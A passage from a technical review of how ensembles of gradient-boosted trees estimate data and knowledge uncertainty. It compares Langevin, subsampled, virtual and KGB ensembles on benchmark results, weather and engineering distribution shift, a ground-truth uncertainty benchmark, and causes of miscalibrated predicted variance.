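Any one of these models would rate F as the safer prediction, but the ensemble rates F as slightly riskier than E and also separates the reasons for the risk. The models give similar predictions for E, whose dose is hard to predict from the available inputs, so training on more patients like E would hardly help. Training on more patients like F probably would help, because the models' predictions for F differ.

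Malinin and colleagues mention two limitations of this formula. It uses only means and variances, so it can miss other features of the combined distribution. For example, if each model predicts a Normal distribution, F's combined distribution has two separate peaks, near 20 and 34 mg, which the formula does not capture. The formula also depends on the scale of the outcome, which can be a problem if predictions for unfamiliar inputs are much larger or smaller than usual. In addition, the variance of a few means is noisy. With ten models, the standard deviation of the means has a random error of roughly 24% if the means follow a Normal distribution.

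### Three ways to make the models differ

Boosting the same data with the same settings and no randomness produces the same model every time, so an ensemble needs some source of variation.

**Random subsampling** is the simplest way to build an ensemble of different boosted models. In each round, the algorithm fits the new tree to a random part of the training data, often half of it, and repeating the training with different random seeds produces different models. Their predictions should differ more where data are sparse, because there they depend more on which cases each tree happened to get. However, the amount of disagreement isn't guaranteed to match the actual uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

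**Langevin boosting** has a stronger theoretical basis. Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova (2020), in *SGLB*, developed it to stop boosting from getting stuck when the loss has several local minima. They add random Normal noise to the gradients in each round, with one draw for choosing the splits and a fresh one for setting the leaf values. They also shrink the existing model slightly before adding the new tree:

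$$F^{(t)}(x) = (1-\gamma\epsilon)\,F^{(t-1)}(x) + \epsilon\,h^{(t)}(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant. Because of the noise, the model never settles completely. It keeps wandering among models that fit the data well, and in the long run it reaches a model with parameters $\theta$ with a frequency proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,(\text{loss}(\theta)\,+\,\text{penalty}(\theta))}.$$

Increasing the constant $\beta$ reduces the noise. Malinin and colleagues set $\beta$ to the number of training cases and use the average NLL as the loss. The exponential then becomes the likelihood of the data multiplied by a prior that favours small leaf values. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the posterior, the probability of each model given the data. Independent runs therefore sample models that are plausible given the data, and these models can differ freely where there are no data. The guarantee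 holds only in the limit of very long training, so a real ensemble of 1,000-tree models only approximates such a sample.

**A virtual ensemble** avoids the cost of training many models. It treats successive stages of one boosted model as the members. Malinin and colleagues train a model with 1,000 trees and use its predictions after 550 trees, 600 trees and so on up to 1,000, which gives ten members. All of these predictions are partial sums that the model computes anyway, so they cost almost nothing extra. (With Langevin boosting, the software also has to undo the later shrinkage.)

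According to its documentation, CatBoost has a built-in way to return several predicted values for each case from a single model trained with the posterior-sampling option. However, all the ensemble members share at least their first 550 trees, and neighbouring members differ by only 50 trees. Errors from the shared trees are the same in every member, so they add nothing to the variance of the means.

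### A simulated grid with a hole in it

To see what these estimates measure, Malinin and colleagues began with synthetic data whose noise they had set. Each case had two categorical inputs with nine possible values each, giving a square grid of 81 combinations. Each combination had its own mean outcome and amount of noise. They generated 1,000 cases for every combination except those inside a heart-shaped region, which they left empty. They then trained ten Langevin models of 1,000 trees each.

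In the cells with data, the total uncertainty matched the true noise. Inside the heart, where there was no data to constrain it, it could take any value. A threshold on the total uncertainty would therefore have flagged the noisy cells and missed an unpredictable part of the heart. The knowledge uncertainty perfectly separated the heart from the cells around it, however noisy those cells were.

This was an easy case because the inputs were categorical. A harder test used continuous inputs and three classes arranged as interleaved spirals. Knowledge uncertainty was again high in regions without data, but it also rose along the borders between classes, where there were plenty of training cases. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this happened because each model placed its splits at slightly different values. Something similar should happen in regression wherever the predicted mean changes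 steeply, so some disagreement between models comes from where the splits fall rather than from missing data.

In both tests, knowledge uncertainty was also much smaller than data uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues concluded that knowledge uncertainty would help detect unfamiliar inputs, but that adding it to a single model's predicted variance would do little to improve the ranking of predictions by likely error.

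### Error ranking and unfamiliar inputs on ten datasets

They then tested this prediction on the ten regression datasets of the original NGBoost benchmark. Each ensemble had ten CatBoost models, trained with natural gradients as in NGBoost, that predict a mean and a variance. They measured how well the uncertainty estimates ranked the errors using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one.

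To test how well uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs, they mixed each test set with an equal number of rows from an unrelated dataset. In most cases this was Year MSD, a dataset of song measurements, so a model trained to predict the strength of concrete was given song measurements as inputs. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, expressed as a percentage. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar row gets a higher uncertainty than a random row from the original test set.

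The table shows the results for Langevin boosting.

| Dataset | Error ranking, one model | Error ranking, ensemble total | Error ranking, ensemble knowledge | Detection, one model | Detection, ensemble total | Detection, ensemble knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 45 | 45 | 37 | 68 | 69 | 80 |
| Concrete | 41 | 42 | 27 | 80 | 81 | 92 |
| Energy | 56 | 56 | 31 | 69 | 89 | 100 |
| Kin8nm | 59 | 59 | 19 | 43 | 43 | 45 |
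| Naval | 76 | 82 | 56 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Power | 32 | 33 | 9 | 47 | 49 | 73 |
| Protein | 48 | 50 | 29 | 84 | 91 | 99 |
| Wine | 32 | 32 | 19 | 56 | 56 | 72 |
| Yacht | 88 | 88 | 78 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| Year MSD | 62 | 63 | 30 | 58 | 60 | 57 |

Random subsampling gave very similar results, so the theoretical advantage of Langevin boosting made little practical difference. On the Concrete dataset, for example, the subsampled ensemble scored 92 for detection using knowledge uncertainty and 79 using total uncertainty.

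Ensembles barely improved error ranking. Their total uncertainty scored within two points of a single model's variance on every dataset except Naval, where it scored six points higher. Ranking by knowledge uncertainty alone was worse on every dataset, and on Power it was only slightly better than a random order. Anyone who only wants to know which familiar cases have large errors probably doesn't need the nine extra models.

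An identity helps to explain this. For any case, the average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the variance of their means, which is the knowledge term. The reduction in squared error from averaging therefore shows how large that term is. On Protein, a single subsampled model had an RMSE of 3.92 and the ensemble 3.90. The squares differ by about 0.16, roughly 1% of the squared error. A term that small can hardly change the order of the cases, except where the data uncertainty is nearly equal. Malinin and colleagues give the related reason that a boosted model is already a sum of many trees, so an average of several such models is just a larger one.

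Knowledge uncertainty was clearly better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar rows, beating it on eight of the ten datasets. On Power, it scored a fairly good 73, compared with a useless 49 for total uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty is so small that it mostly disappears when added to data uncertainty, so a user who wants to catch unfamiliar inputs as well as noisy ones needs a separate threshold for it.

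The most important exception is Kin8nm, where the ensemble scored 45, disagreeing slightly less about the songs than about ordinary test cases. Malinin and colleagues don't explain why, but a possible reason is the way trees extrapolate. Beyond the outermost split, every model's prediction is constant, so the disagreement between models is constant too. If three models have their last splits on age at 78, 80 and 82, they disagree exactly as much about a patient of 90 as about an otherwise identical patient of 104. Rows from another dataset probably often lie beyond the outermost splits, and the ensemble can then detect them only if its models happen to disagree at the edge of the data, as they evidently did on Energy but not on Kin8nm.

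Song data presented as concrete data also poorly represents the inputs that cause trouble in practice. Patients at a new hospital, for example, have ages and weights within the usual ranges but in different combinations. Later results from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, suggest that this matters a lot. An NGBoost ensemble's score for telling red wines from white fell from 86 to 52 once the two groups were equally far from the training data.

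### How much a virtual ensemble loses

Virtual ensembles did much worse at detection. Their knowledge uncertainty scored 56 on Concrete, compared with 92 for ten separate models, and it was below chance on five of the ten datasets, with a low of 32 on Energy. The variance of a single Langevin model was a better detector on seven of the ten. But the virtual ensemble had found the hole in the simulated grid perfectly, and virtual ensembles did far better on eight classification datasets, most of which have categorical inputs. Malinin and colleagues suggest that categorical inputs make the stages of a model more diverse.

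Oddly, the virtual ensemble's knowledge uncertainty often ranked errors better than the real ensemble's, scoring 54 against 31 on Energy and 35 against 19 on Kin8nm. This may be because the virtual ensemble measures how much the later trees were still changing a prediction, and that change is likely to be large where the model fits badly. Even so, its knowledge uncertainty ranked errors no better than a single model's variance did.

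The trees in a random forest do not depend on one another, unlike the stages of a boosted model. Malinin and colleagues split a forest into a virtual ensemble of ten parts, each with 100 trees, and compared it with an ensemble of ten whole forests. Both scored 80 for detecting unfamiliar inputs on the Concrete dataset, which supports the view that dependence between stages weakens virtual ensembles in boosting. A forest can therefore add a check for unfamiliar inputs to an existing boosted model with little extra computation, although ten separate boosted models did better on most of the datasets. Standard forests don't predict a variance for the outcome, so they can't replace the boosted model's estimate of data uncertainty.

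### Starting each model from a different random function

*Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) proposed a way to make the models disagree more where data are missing. The method, called KGB, builds each member in four steps:

1. Generate a random function by adding up trees with random splits and random leaf values.
2. Subtract this function, along with a little random noise, from the training outcomes.
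3. Train an ordinary boosted model on what remains.
4. Add the random function back to the boosted model's predictions.

Where there are training data, the boosted model learns to cancel the random function. If the function adds 5 mg for some group of patients, the model learns to predict 5 mg less for them. In a gap in the data, the model can't learn this correction, so each member keeps its own random values and their predictions differ. The paper proves that the members are, in the limit, samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process.

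Compared with a subsampled ensemble on the same ten datasets, the detection score rose from 74 to 87 on Wine and from 80 to 88 on Boston. Predictions also became more accurate, with the RMSE of a single model on Concrete falling from 5.21 to 4.36. On Kin8nm, detection fell to 41, even further below chance. This is not very surprising, because the random trees take their possible splits from the training data, so the random functions are as flat as the boosted ones beyond the outermost split.

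KGB's knowledge uncertainty also ranked errors better than the older ensembles' did on nine of the ten datasets, scoring 60 on Energy and 31 on Power. But KGB assumes the same amount of noise for every case, so it can't flag predictions that are unreliable because the outcome is noisy. On Kin8nm, it scored only 20 for error ranking, while the variance of an ordinary single model scored 59 on that model's own errors.

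### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement between models can only reveal errors that they don't share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes current estimates of knowledge uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". Suppose the noise in some group has a standard deviation of 2 mg, and every model predicts 3 mg too little for that group. The squared residuals average $4 + 9 = 13$, so each model learns a standard deviation of about 3.6 mg. Under the law of total variance, the estimate of data uncertainty is then too high and the estimate of knowledge uncertainty is zero, although a better model could remove most of the error.

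Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with an ensemble of neural networks on simulated data. On the left of the input range, the true curve oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. The networks all smooth over the oscillations in much the same way, so they predict far too much noise there and disagree little. Shallow trees with too few rounds could fail in the same way, although the demonstration did not test boosted trees.

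The shared error raises the total variance, so a threshold on the total can still flag these cases. Mistaking this error for noise matters when someone uses the split to decide what to do next. They might wrongly conclude, for instance, that a group is inherently unpredictable and that improving the model would be a waste of time. If the shared error occurs only on inputs outside the training data, it leaves no training residuals, so neither part of the variance can reflect it.

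Jiménez and colleagues also object that many ensembles capture only the randomness of the training procedure, and not how the model would change with a different sample of patients. Subsampled and Langevin ensembles both seem open to this criticism, because all their members learn from the same training set. Giving each member its own part of the data is one way to include some of the missing variation.

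### Boosted ensembles in recent applications

*TACK* (2026), a study of drug candidates that make cells break down harmful proteins, selects its ensemble from 500 candidate models, half XGBoost and half neural networks. Each was trained on one of 25 overlapping parts of the data with one of ten sets of inputs. Selection starts with the five best models and repeatedly adds whichever candidate most improves the combined prediction. *TACK* uses the standard deviation of the members' predictions to flag predictions that need further validation.

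Mixing trees with neural networks should help with shared errors, since the two kinds of model are unlikely to fail on the same inputs. But the signal leaves out data uncertainty, as it did with the five neural networks in the warfarin study. *TACK* evaluates the signal by its rank correlation with the absolute error and describes a positive correlation as a sign of good calibration, although rank correlation only tests how well the signal ranks predictions by error.

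Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, used ensembles of boosted trees and of neural networks to predict ordered grades, such as the severity of a disease. Numbering the grades allows the use of the law of total variance but assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. Their alternative splits the grades into yes-or-no questions. On 23 datasets, it detected errors significantly better than the standard measures.

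They also warn against training on a loss that is not a proper scoring rule. If three grades are equally likely, a loss based on the distance between grades is lowest when the model gives the middle grade a probability of 100%. Adding more models would not help, because they would all learn to give the middle grade that same probability.

*AGNBoost* (2025) uses a virtual ensemble in astronomy. It estimates properties of galaxies, including redshift, which indicates distance, from their brightness in James Webb Space Telescope images. For redshift, it trains a single XGBoostLSS model and combines three sources of uncertainty: the spread of the predicted distribution, the variance between stages of the model, and the effect of measurement errors in the brightness. It estimates the last by perturbing each galaxy's measurements 100 times and recording how much the prediction changes. This addition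 is useful because neither part of the law of total variance accounts for the known measurement error of an individual case.

*AGNBoost* calls the virtual ensemble "computationally 'free'" and its variance a robust estimate of knowledge uncertainty. The results of Malinin and colleagues give reason to doubt that the estimate is robust, particularly because all the inputs here are continuous. The theoretical guarantee is also limited to Langevin boosting, which *AGNBoost* does not say it uses.

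The model needs a warning for unfamiliar inputs. On simulated galaxies like those in its training data, 0.15% of its predicted redshifts were off by more than 15%. The figure was 19.8% on 288 real galaxies with precisely measured redshifts, and 54.6% on galaxies simulated from a different set of templates. A simple check of the virtual ensemble would be to compare the variance between its stages across these three groups and see whether it rises on the unfamiliar galaxies.

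## Tests under real data shift and against known uncertainty

*Shifts* makes this kind of comparison on a large scale with a weather task. The task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground from 123 inputs, most of them outputs of three weather forecasting models. The full dataset has 10 million rows from about 8,000 weather stations, covering September 2018 to September 2019. The test is from 2021, but its boosted trees predict a mean and a variance for each case, and the shift in the data is real.

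### Weather in new climates and months

The training data are 3.1 million rows from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates, all from before 8 April 2019. About half of the 1.14 million evaluation rows come from the same climates and months. The rest come from snow and polar climates between mid-May and early July. The ensemble consists of ten CatBoost models trained with different random seeds.

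The ensemble's RMSE was 1.52 degrees on the familiar rows and 2.37 on the shifted ones. When the training data also included the missing climates and months, the RMSE on the shifted rows was still 2.04, so more than half of the gap probably reflects weather that is harder to forecast even with suitable training data.

The main measure of the warning signal is the area under the retention curve, calculated here by replacing each withheld prediction with the true temperature. Lower is better, and the area was 2.32 for a single CatBoost model and 1.34 for the ensemble. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If predictions are withheld in random order, it is half the mean squared error, and any reduction below that comes from the ranking. The table makes this comparison and includes the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

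| Model | RMSE, familiar rows | RMSE, shifted rows | Area, random order | Area, actual order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CatBoost model | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 1% |
| Ten CatBoost models | 1.52 | 2.37 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 33% |
| One FT-Transformer | 1.62 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 1.39 | 34% |
| FT-Transformer ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 1.17 | 37% |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.82 | 1.15 | 37% |

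The variance of a single CatBoost model ranked the squared errors hardly better than chance. It also scored only 43.4 on the $F_1$ curve, which counts a forecast as acceptable if it is within one degree, while random order would give about 43. But a single FT-Transformer did about as well as ten CatBoost models, so one model's variance can rank errors on this task. The problem seems to lie in how these CatBoost models were fitted.

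*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) reports an ENCE of 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for the ensemble. The ENCE is the gap between predicted and actual error, divided by the predicted error and averaged over bins of cases. A bin in which the predicted spread is too wide has a relative gap of at most 1, so an average of 3.55 means that errors were often several times larger than predicted. Each model was trained for 20,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.3, which may well have shrunk the training residuals far below the errors on new data. The single models' spreads also varied more between cases, relative to their average, than the ensemble's did (0.55 against 0.39), and the extra variation was evidently mostly noise.

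Averaging ten such variances helps a lot. On the smaller development set, Lakara and colleagues report an area of 1.42 for the average of the ensemble's variances, 1.29 for the variance of its means and 1.27 for the total. Random order would give about 1.69. The variance of the means, which measures knowledge uncertainty, ranked errors almost as well as the total here, although it did much worse than the total on the ten small datasets in the previous section.

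One reason is that the weather models disagree more. The variance of their predicted means, estimated from how much averaging reduced the squared error, was about 0.25 on the familiar rows and 1.14 on the shifted ones. This variance more than quadrupled under the shift, while the ensemble's squared error rose 2.4-fold. On the shifted rows, the variance equalled about a sixth of a single model's squared error, compared with roughly 1% on the Protein dataset.

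Knowledge uncertainty was also better than total variance at telling shifted rows from familiar ones. On a detection score where 50 is chance, total variance scored 66, the variance of the means scored 78, and a measure based on the average KL divergence between the members' distributions scored 80.

Half of the evaluation rows are shifted, and those rows have larger errors, so a signal could do fairly well just by separating the two halves. Withholding every shifted row before any familiar one, in random order within each half, would give the ensemble an area of about 1.58. Its actual area of 1.34 is better, so the signal must also have ranked errors within at least one of the halves. *Shifts* attributes the ensemble's area of 1.227 on the development set to total variance, but Lakara and colleagues obtained 1.227 with the KL-based measure and 1.271 with total variance. If the same mix-up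 affects the evaluation set, total variance was slightly worse there than the table indicates.

Lakara and colleagues also proposed a new uncertainty score, which reduced the area on the development set to 0.58. It is

$$\max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)\big) + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

They describe $x$ only as a prediction with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $x$ is the actual outcome, as in the very similar formula for the NLL, the score contains the squared error that it is supposed to predict. That would explain the large improvement, but nobody could calculate the score until the outcome was known, which is too late for a warning.

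### Engineering models outside their training range

More recently, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods, including a single NGBoost model, on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. At the first level, the test cases are a random part of the data. At the second, they lean towards one end of some physical variable but still overlap with the training cases. At the third, the hard shift, the training and test cases have little or no overlap in operating conditions. For example, a model trained on concrete up to 28 days old has to predict the strength of older concrete, and a power plant model trained on the cooler 75% of hours has to make predictions for the hottest 25%.

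With a random split, the conformal methods' 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods, including NGBoost, that always give an interval. A statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks, so switching between them would not have been a reliable fix.

The methods failed for different reasons, and this matters for warnings:

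- The intervals of tree-based methods stopped changing beyond the training range, as the structure of trees implies.
- Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow, so they could still pick out the riskiest cases.
- Gaussian processes could reach full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the outcome.

Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on the training conditions only, as a user would have to. Improvements on validation data predicted improvements with a random split and under the mild shift, but not under the hard shift, where the rank correlation was only 0.04.

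Two of the hard shifts change the relationship between inputs and outcome while the inputs stay mostly within their usual range. In one, a low-cost sensor measures carbon monoxide on an Italian street, and the model is tested on data from the sensor's first winter. At most 1.6% of the winter rows lie outside the training range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing change how the sensor responds to the gas. A predicted variance depends only on the inputs and the training data, so it can't reveal such a change. Detecting it requires at least a few new reference measurements.

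This dataset is also the only one of the seven with field measurements over time. Several of the others come from simulators or laboratory tests, and the training sets had at most 3,000 rows, so the coverage figures may not hold for large industrial datasets.

### Real inputs with known uncertainty

With real data, it is impossible to check directly whether a model estimates data and knowledge uncertainty correctly, because nobody knows their true values. Wizgall and colleagues get around this by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes themselves:

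1. Choose a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might link inputs to outcomes.
2. Draw one function from the prior and treat it as the truth.
3. Calculate its value for each training case and add Normal noise of a known size.
4. Work out which functions from the prior are still plausible given the training data, and how probable each one is. This is the reference posterior, and 1,000 draws from it represent it in practice.

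The method under test receives only the training data from step 3. The noise variance is the true data uncertainty. Where the plausible functions differ, the data do not determine the answer, and the variance of the functions' values measures the resulting uncertainty.

The benchmark draws functions from three priors: Gaussian processes (smooth or rough functions), sums of 200 trees (step functions), and small neural networks. It has four noise patterns: constant noise, noise that rises steadily in one direction, two separate noisy regions, and a sudden jump. The training cases either cover the whole input space evenly or leave out the outermost fifth of it. This gives 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks. Wizgall and colleagues ran 17 methods on each task with ten random seeds.

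### The deployment gap

Their measure of total uncertainty is the posterior risk, which is the expected squared error of a model's prediction, averaged over the noise and all the functions that are still plausible. It has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma_\varepsilon^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sigma_f^2(x)}_{\text{posterior variance}} + \underbrace{\big(\hat a(x)-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}}.$$

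Here $\hat a(x)$ is the model's prediction, $m(x)$ is the average of the plausible functions and $\sigma_f^2(x)$ is their variance. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the prediction and the best prediction that the data allow. It can arise when the model is too simple or of the wrong type, or when its training stopped too early. The true knowledge uncertainty is the sum of the posterior variance and the deployment gap.

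For example, suppose the noise variance for a patient is 36, and the plausible functions give doses that average 40 mg with a variance of 9. If an ensemble's members predict 32, 33 and 34 mg, its prediction is 33 mg. The posterior risk is $36 + 9 + 49 = 94$, and the true knowledge uncertainty is $9 + 49 = 58$. The variance of the members' predictions is only 0.7. Even if it were 9, matching the variance of the plausible functions, it would still leave out the 49 that comes from the 7 mg gap between the ensemble's prediction and the average of 40 mg.

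This puts a number on the problem of shared errors that Jiménez and colleagues raised.

Wizgall and colleagues measure how far a prediction is from the average plausible function instead of the true one because a prediction can be right by luck. If a model with no data on children happens to predict the right dose for a child, its error is zero, but a doctor has no good reason to trust the prediction.

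### How well the estimates match the truth

Across the 17 methods, the average rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for knowledge uncertainty. The best methods for both were a Gaussian process with a second process for the noise, and a neural network designed to keep dissimilar inputs apart. Every method's estimate of knowledge uncertainty agreed better with the posterior variance alone than with the full target, which also includes the deployment gap.

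The benchmark includes four methods based on boosted trees:

- **NGBoost-Bag** averages 5 to 25 NGBoost models, each trained on a different sample of the training data.
- **CatBoost-PS** is an ensemble of models trained with Langevin boosting.
- **CatBoost-KGB** starts each model from a different random function and assumes constant noise.
- **NGBoost-NIG** is a single model that outputs both kinds of uncertainty.

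For knowledge uncertainty, the tree methods were mediocre when the true function came from the tree prior, which produces step functions (average rank 9.0 out of 17), and fairly poor otherwise (12.8). Their performance on a real problem therefore depends partly on whether the true relationship has sharp steps, which a user rarely knows.

Small ensembles explain some of this. Variance computed from only a few predictions is noisy. According to Wizgall and colleagues, this noise alone limits the rank correlation with the truth to about 0.7 for ten members and about 0.97 for 128. Some of the neural network methods can generate 128 predictions from a single trained network, whereas each member of a boosted ensemble requires a new training run.

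The benchmark also has limits. Its ground truth depends on the chosen priors, the noise is always Normal and varies in size along a single direction in the inputs, and the scores measure only the ranking.

### Two uncertainties from one model

A user who wants separate thresholds for noisy cases and unfamiliar ones needs two estimates that carry different information. Some correlation between them is natural, because noise makes the function harder to learn. In the benchmark, the true noise and posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was close to this for NGBoost-Bag (0.33) and CatBoost-PS (0.52), but it was 1.00 for NGBoost-NIG.

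NIG stands for Normal-inverse-gamma, a distribution over the mean and variance of a Normal distribution. The idea is that a single model can express doubt about its own mean and variance, which would make an ensemble unnecessary. For each case, the model predicts a location and three other parameters, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the two uncertainties are

$$\text{data} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{knowledge} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} = \frac{\text{data}}{\nu}.$$

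Knowledge uncertainty is therefore data uncertainty divided by $\nu$. If $\nu$ is nearly the same for all cases, both estimates rank the cases in the same order.

Minimising the NLL does little to steer $\nu$ toward a useful value, because the NLL depends only on the predictive distribution of the outcome, and many values of $\nu$ give the same one. Suppose the total variance is 100. With $\nu = 1$ the split is 50 for data and 50 for knowledge, with $\nu = 9$ it is 90 and 10, and with $\nu = 99$ it is 99 and 1. If $\beta$ changes to keep the total at 100, the predictive distribution is identical in all three cases, so the NLL is the same for every split, whatever the outcome.

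The training objective also includes a penalty that multiplies the size of the error by an expression that grows with $\nu$, to discourage confidence where the model is wrong. But errors are also large where the outcome is noisy, so the penalty lowers $\nu$ there and wrongly raises the estimate of knowledge uncertainty. Another penalty pulls every prediction towards a fixed reference with $\nu = 1$, which probably also keeps $\nu$ from varying much.

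Using the second output as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would therefore flag the same cases as using the first. Wizgall and colleagues trained this model with ordinary gradients because they had no usable Fisher information for its objective, so the result is not evidence against natural gradients.

### Telling red wine from white

They also tested how well knowledge uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs in real data. They trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether it assigned higher knowledge uncertainty to red wines than to white wines left out of training. For comparison, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average of the training data, adjusting for the inputs' variation and correlation. It requires no outcomes or predictive model.

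Red wines lie far from white ones, which makes the task easy. In a second version, Wizgall and colleagues selected red and white wines at similar Mahalanobis distances from the training data. A classifier trained on examples of both colours shows that these wines still differ in how their measurements combine. The table gives the detection scores.

| Signal | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
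| CatBoost-KGB | 96.9 | 57.2 |
| NGBoost-Bag | 86.2 | 51.9 |
| CatBoost-PS | 79.5 | 54.0 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 67.1 | 55.8 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96.8 | 66.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.2 | 53.7 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 99.7 | 95.4 |

On all wines, no tree method did better than the simple distance, and bagged NGBoost was 12 points worse. With distance matched, bagged NGBoost was barely above chance. The NGBoost ensemble therefore added nothing here beyond what a check on the inputs would have provided with much less computation. CatBoost-KGB came close to the distance on the easy version, which fits its design, since its models keep their random differences where training data are missing.

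The methods that best matched the known uncertainty in the main benchmark were among the best at detecting red wines on the easy version, but scored only 53 to 55 on the matched version. Ensembles of neural networks did best on the matched version, although they had tracked the true uncertainty among white wines much less closely. A good detection score on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on another, and neither score can replace comparing the estimates with a known truth.

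The wine test also does not measure the size of the errors. A model trained on white wines might predict the quality of some red wines well, and flagging those would be a false alarm for anyone who only wants to catch bad predictions.

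## Why the predicted variance comes out too small or too large, and how it is corrected

Even for familiar inputs, a boosted model's predicted variance can be several times too small or too large. To understand why, it helps to first work out what the variance would be with unlimited data.

### What the variance becomes with unlimited data

Suppose the outcome for inputs $x$ has a true mean $f(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2(x)$, and the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The NLL of a Normal forecast, averaged over the possible outcomes at $x$, is

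$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{R(x)}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad R(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2 \mid x\big].$$

Its derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $(\sigma^2-R)/(2\sigma^4)$. This is negative when $\sigma^2$ is below $R$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $\sigma^2 = R(x)$, the mean squared residual at $x$. The residual is the noise plus the gap $f(x)-\mu$, and the noise averages zero, so

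$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_\varepsilon^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu\big)^2.$$

The fitted variance therefore includes the squared error of the fitted mean, so errors shared by a whole ensemble inflate its estimate of data uncertainty, and a large variance can still indicate these errors where there are training cases.

A model trained with the NLL can predict a large variance where it could have improved the mean instead. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine curve with very little noise. It reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates when the loss was squared error, but with the NLL it still had not fitted part of the curve after ten million, and it predicted a large variance there. The ordinary gradient for the mean is the error divided by $\sigma^2$, so once the variance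 has grown in a badly fitted region, the model learns very little from the cases in it. On a dataset of physical interactions, the cases that the network failed to fit were the most important ones to predict correctly.

NGBoost largely avoids this problem because its natural gradient for the mean is the plain residual. The XGBoost leaf formula still has it because it weights each residual by $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose a leaf contains one case with a residual of 10 and a $\sigma$ of 10, and another with a residual of 0 and a $\sigma$ of 1. The natural gradient moves the mean towards 5, while the XGBoost formula moves it towards 0.1.

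### Overfitting and stopping too early

The predicted variance is learned from residuals on cases the model has already fitted, and with limited data these can be smaller than its errors on new cases. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) writes the loss for a case with residual $r$ as $\tfrac12(\Lambda r^2-\log\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda = 1/\sigma^2$ is the precision. If the model fits a case exactly, $r$ is zero and the loss keeps falling as $\Lambda$ grows, so training pushes the predicted variance towards zero. In trees with many cases per leaf, the variance can't fall that far, but overfitting still makes it too small. If overfitting makes the training residuals half as large as the errors on new cases, the predicted standard deviation is also half of what it should be, and a 90% Normal interval covers only 59% of outcomes.

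Stopping early has the opposite effect. The predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ starts at the standard deviation of all the training outcomes, which is too large for most cases. The natural gradient for $\log\sigma$ is never above ½, so at NGBoost's default learning rate of 0.01 and a line-search factor of 1, each round lowers $\log\sigma$ by at most 0.005. Larger line-search factors allow faster decreases. At a factor of 1, $\sigma$ is at least 61% of its starting value for every case after 100 rounds, and at least 30% after 244 rounds, the best stopping point in the Boston housing example. The easiest cases then have spreads that are much too wide, and the differences between cases are too small.

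The mean and the variance may also need different numbers of boosting rounds. Zhang, Hepp and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adaptive Step-Length Selection in Gradient Boosting for Generalized Additive Models*, using a form of boosting that updates either the mean or the spread in each round. With ordinary gradients and a fixed step length, a large $\sigma$ makes the steps for the mean tiny, so training can end long before the mean fits well. They solve this by choosing a separate step length for each parameter. The natural gradient removes much of this imbalance, but NGBoost still uses one line-search factor and one stopping point for both parameters. It can therefore overfit the mean while the predicted spread for some cases is still too close to its starting value.

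### The wrong distribution

The derivation of the limit uses only squared errors, so the variance can be right even if the outcomes are far from Normal. Intervals calculated from a Normal distribution will then be wrong. Suppose 98% of errors have a standard deviation of 3, the other 2% have one of 30, and the inputs don't distinguish the two groups. The correct overall standard deviation is 5.2. For a Normal distribution with that standard deviation, the 60% interval contains 84% of outcomes, and about 11 outcomes in 1,000 fall outside the 99.9% interval, where 1 is expected.

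*Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* trained NGBoost on 2.2 million operations in New Zealand to predict how many of the following 90 days each patient would spend alive and out of hospital. The outcome has a long lower tail. In the test year, 21% of patients had the maximum of 89 days and 1% had zero days, far more than had one day. NGBoost's 60% intervals contained 90% of outcomes.

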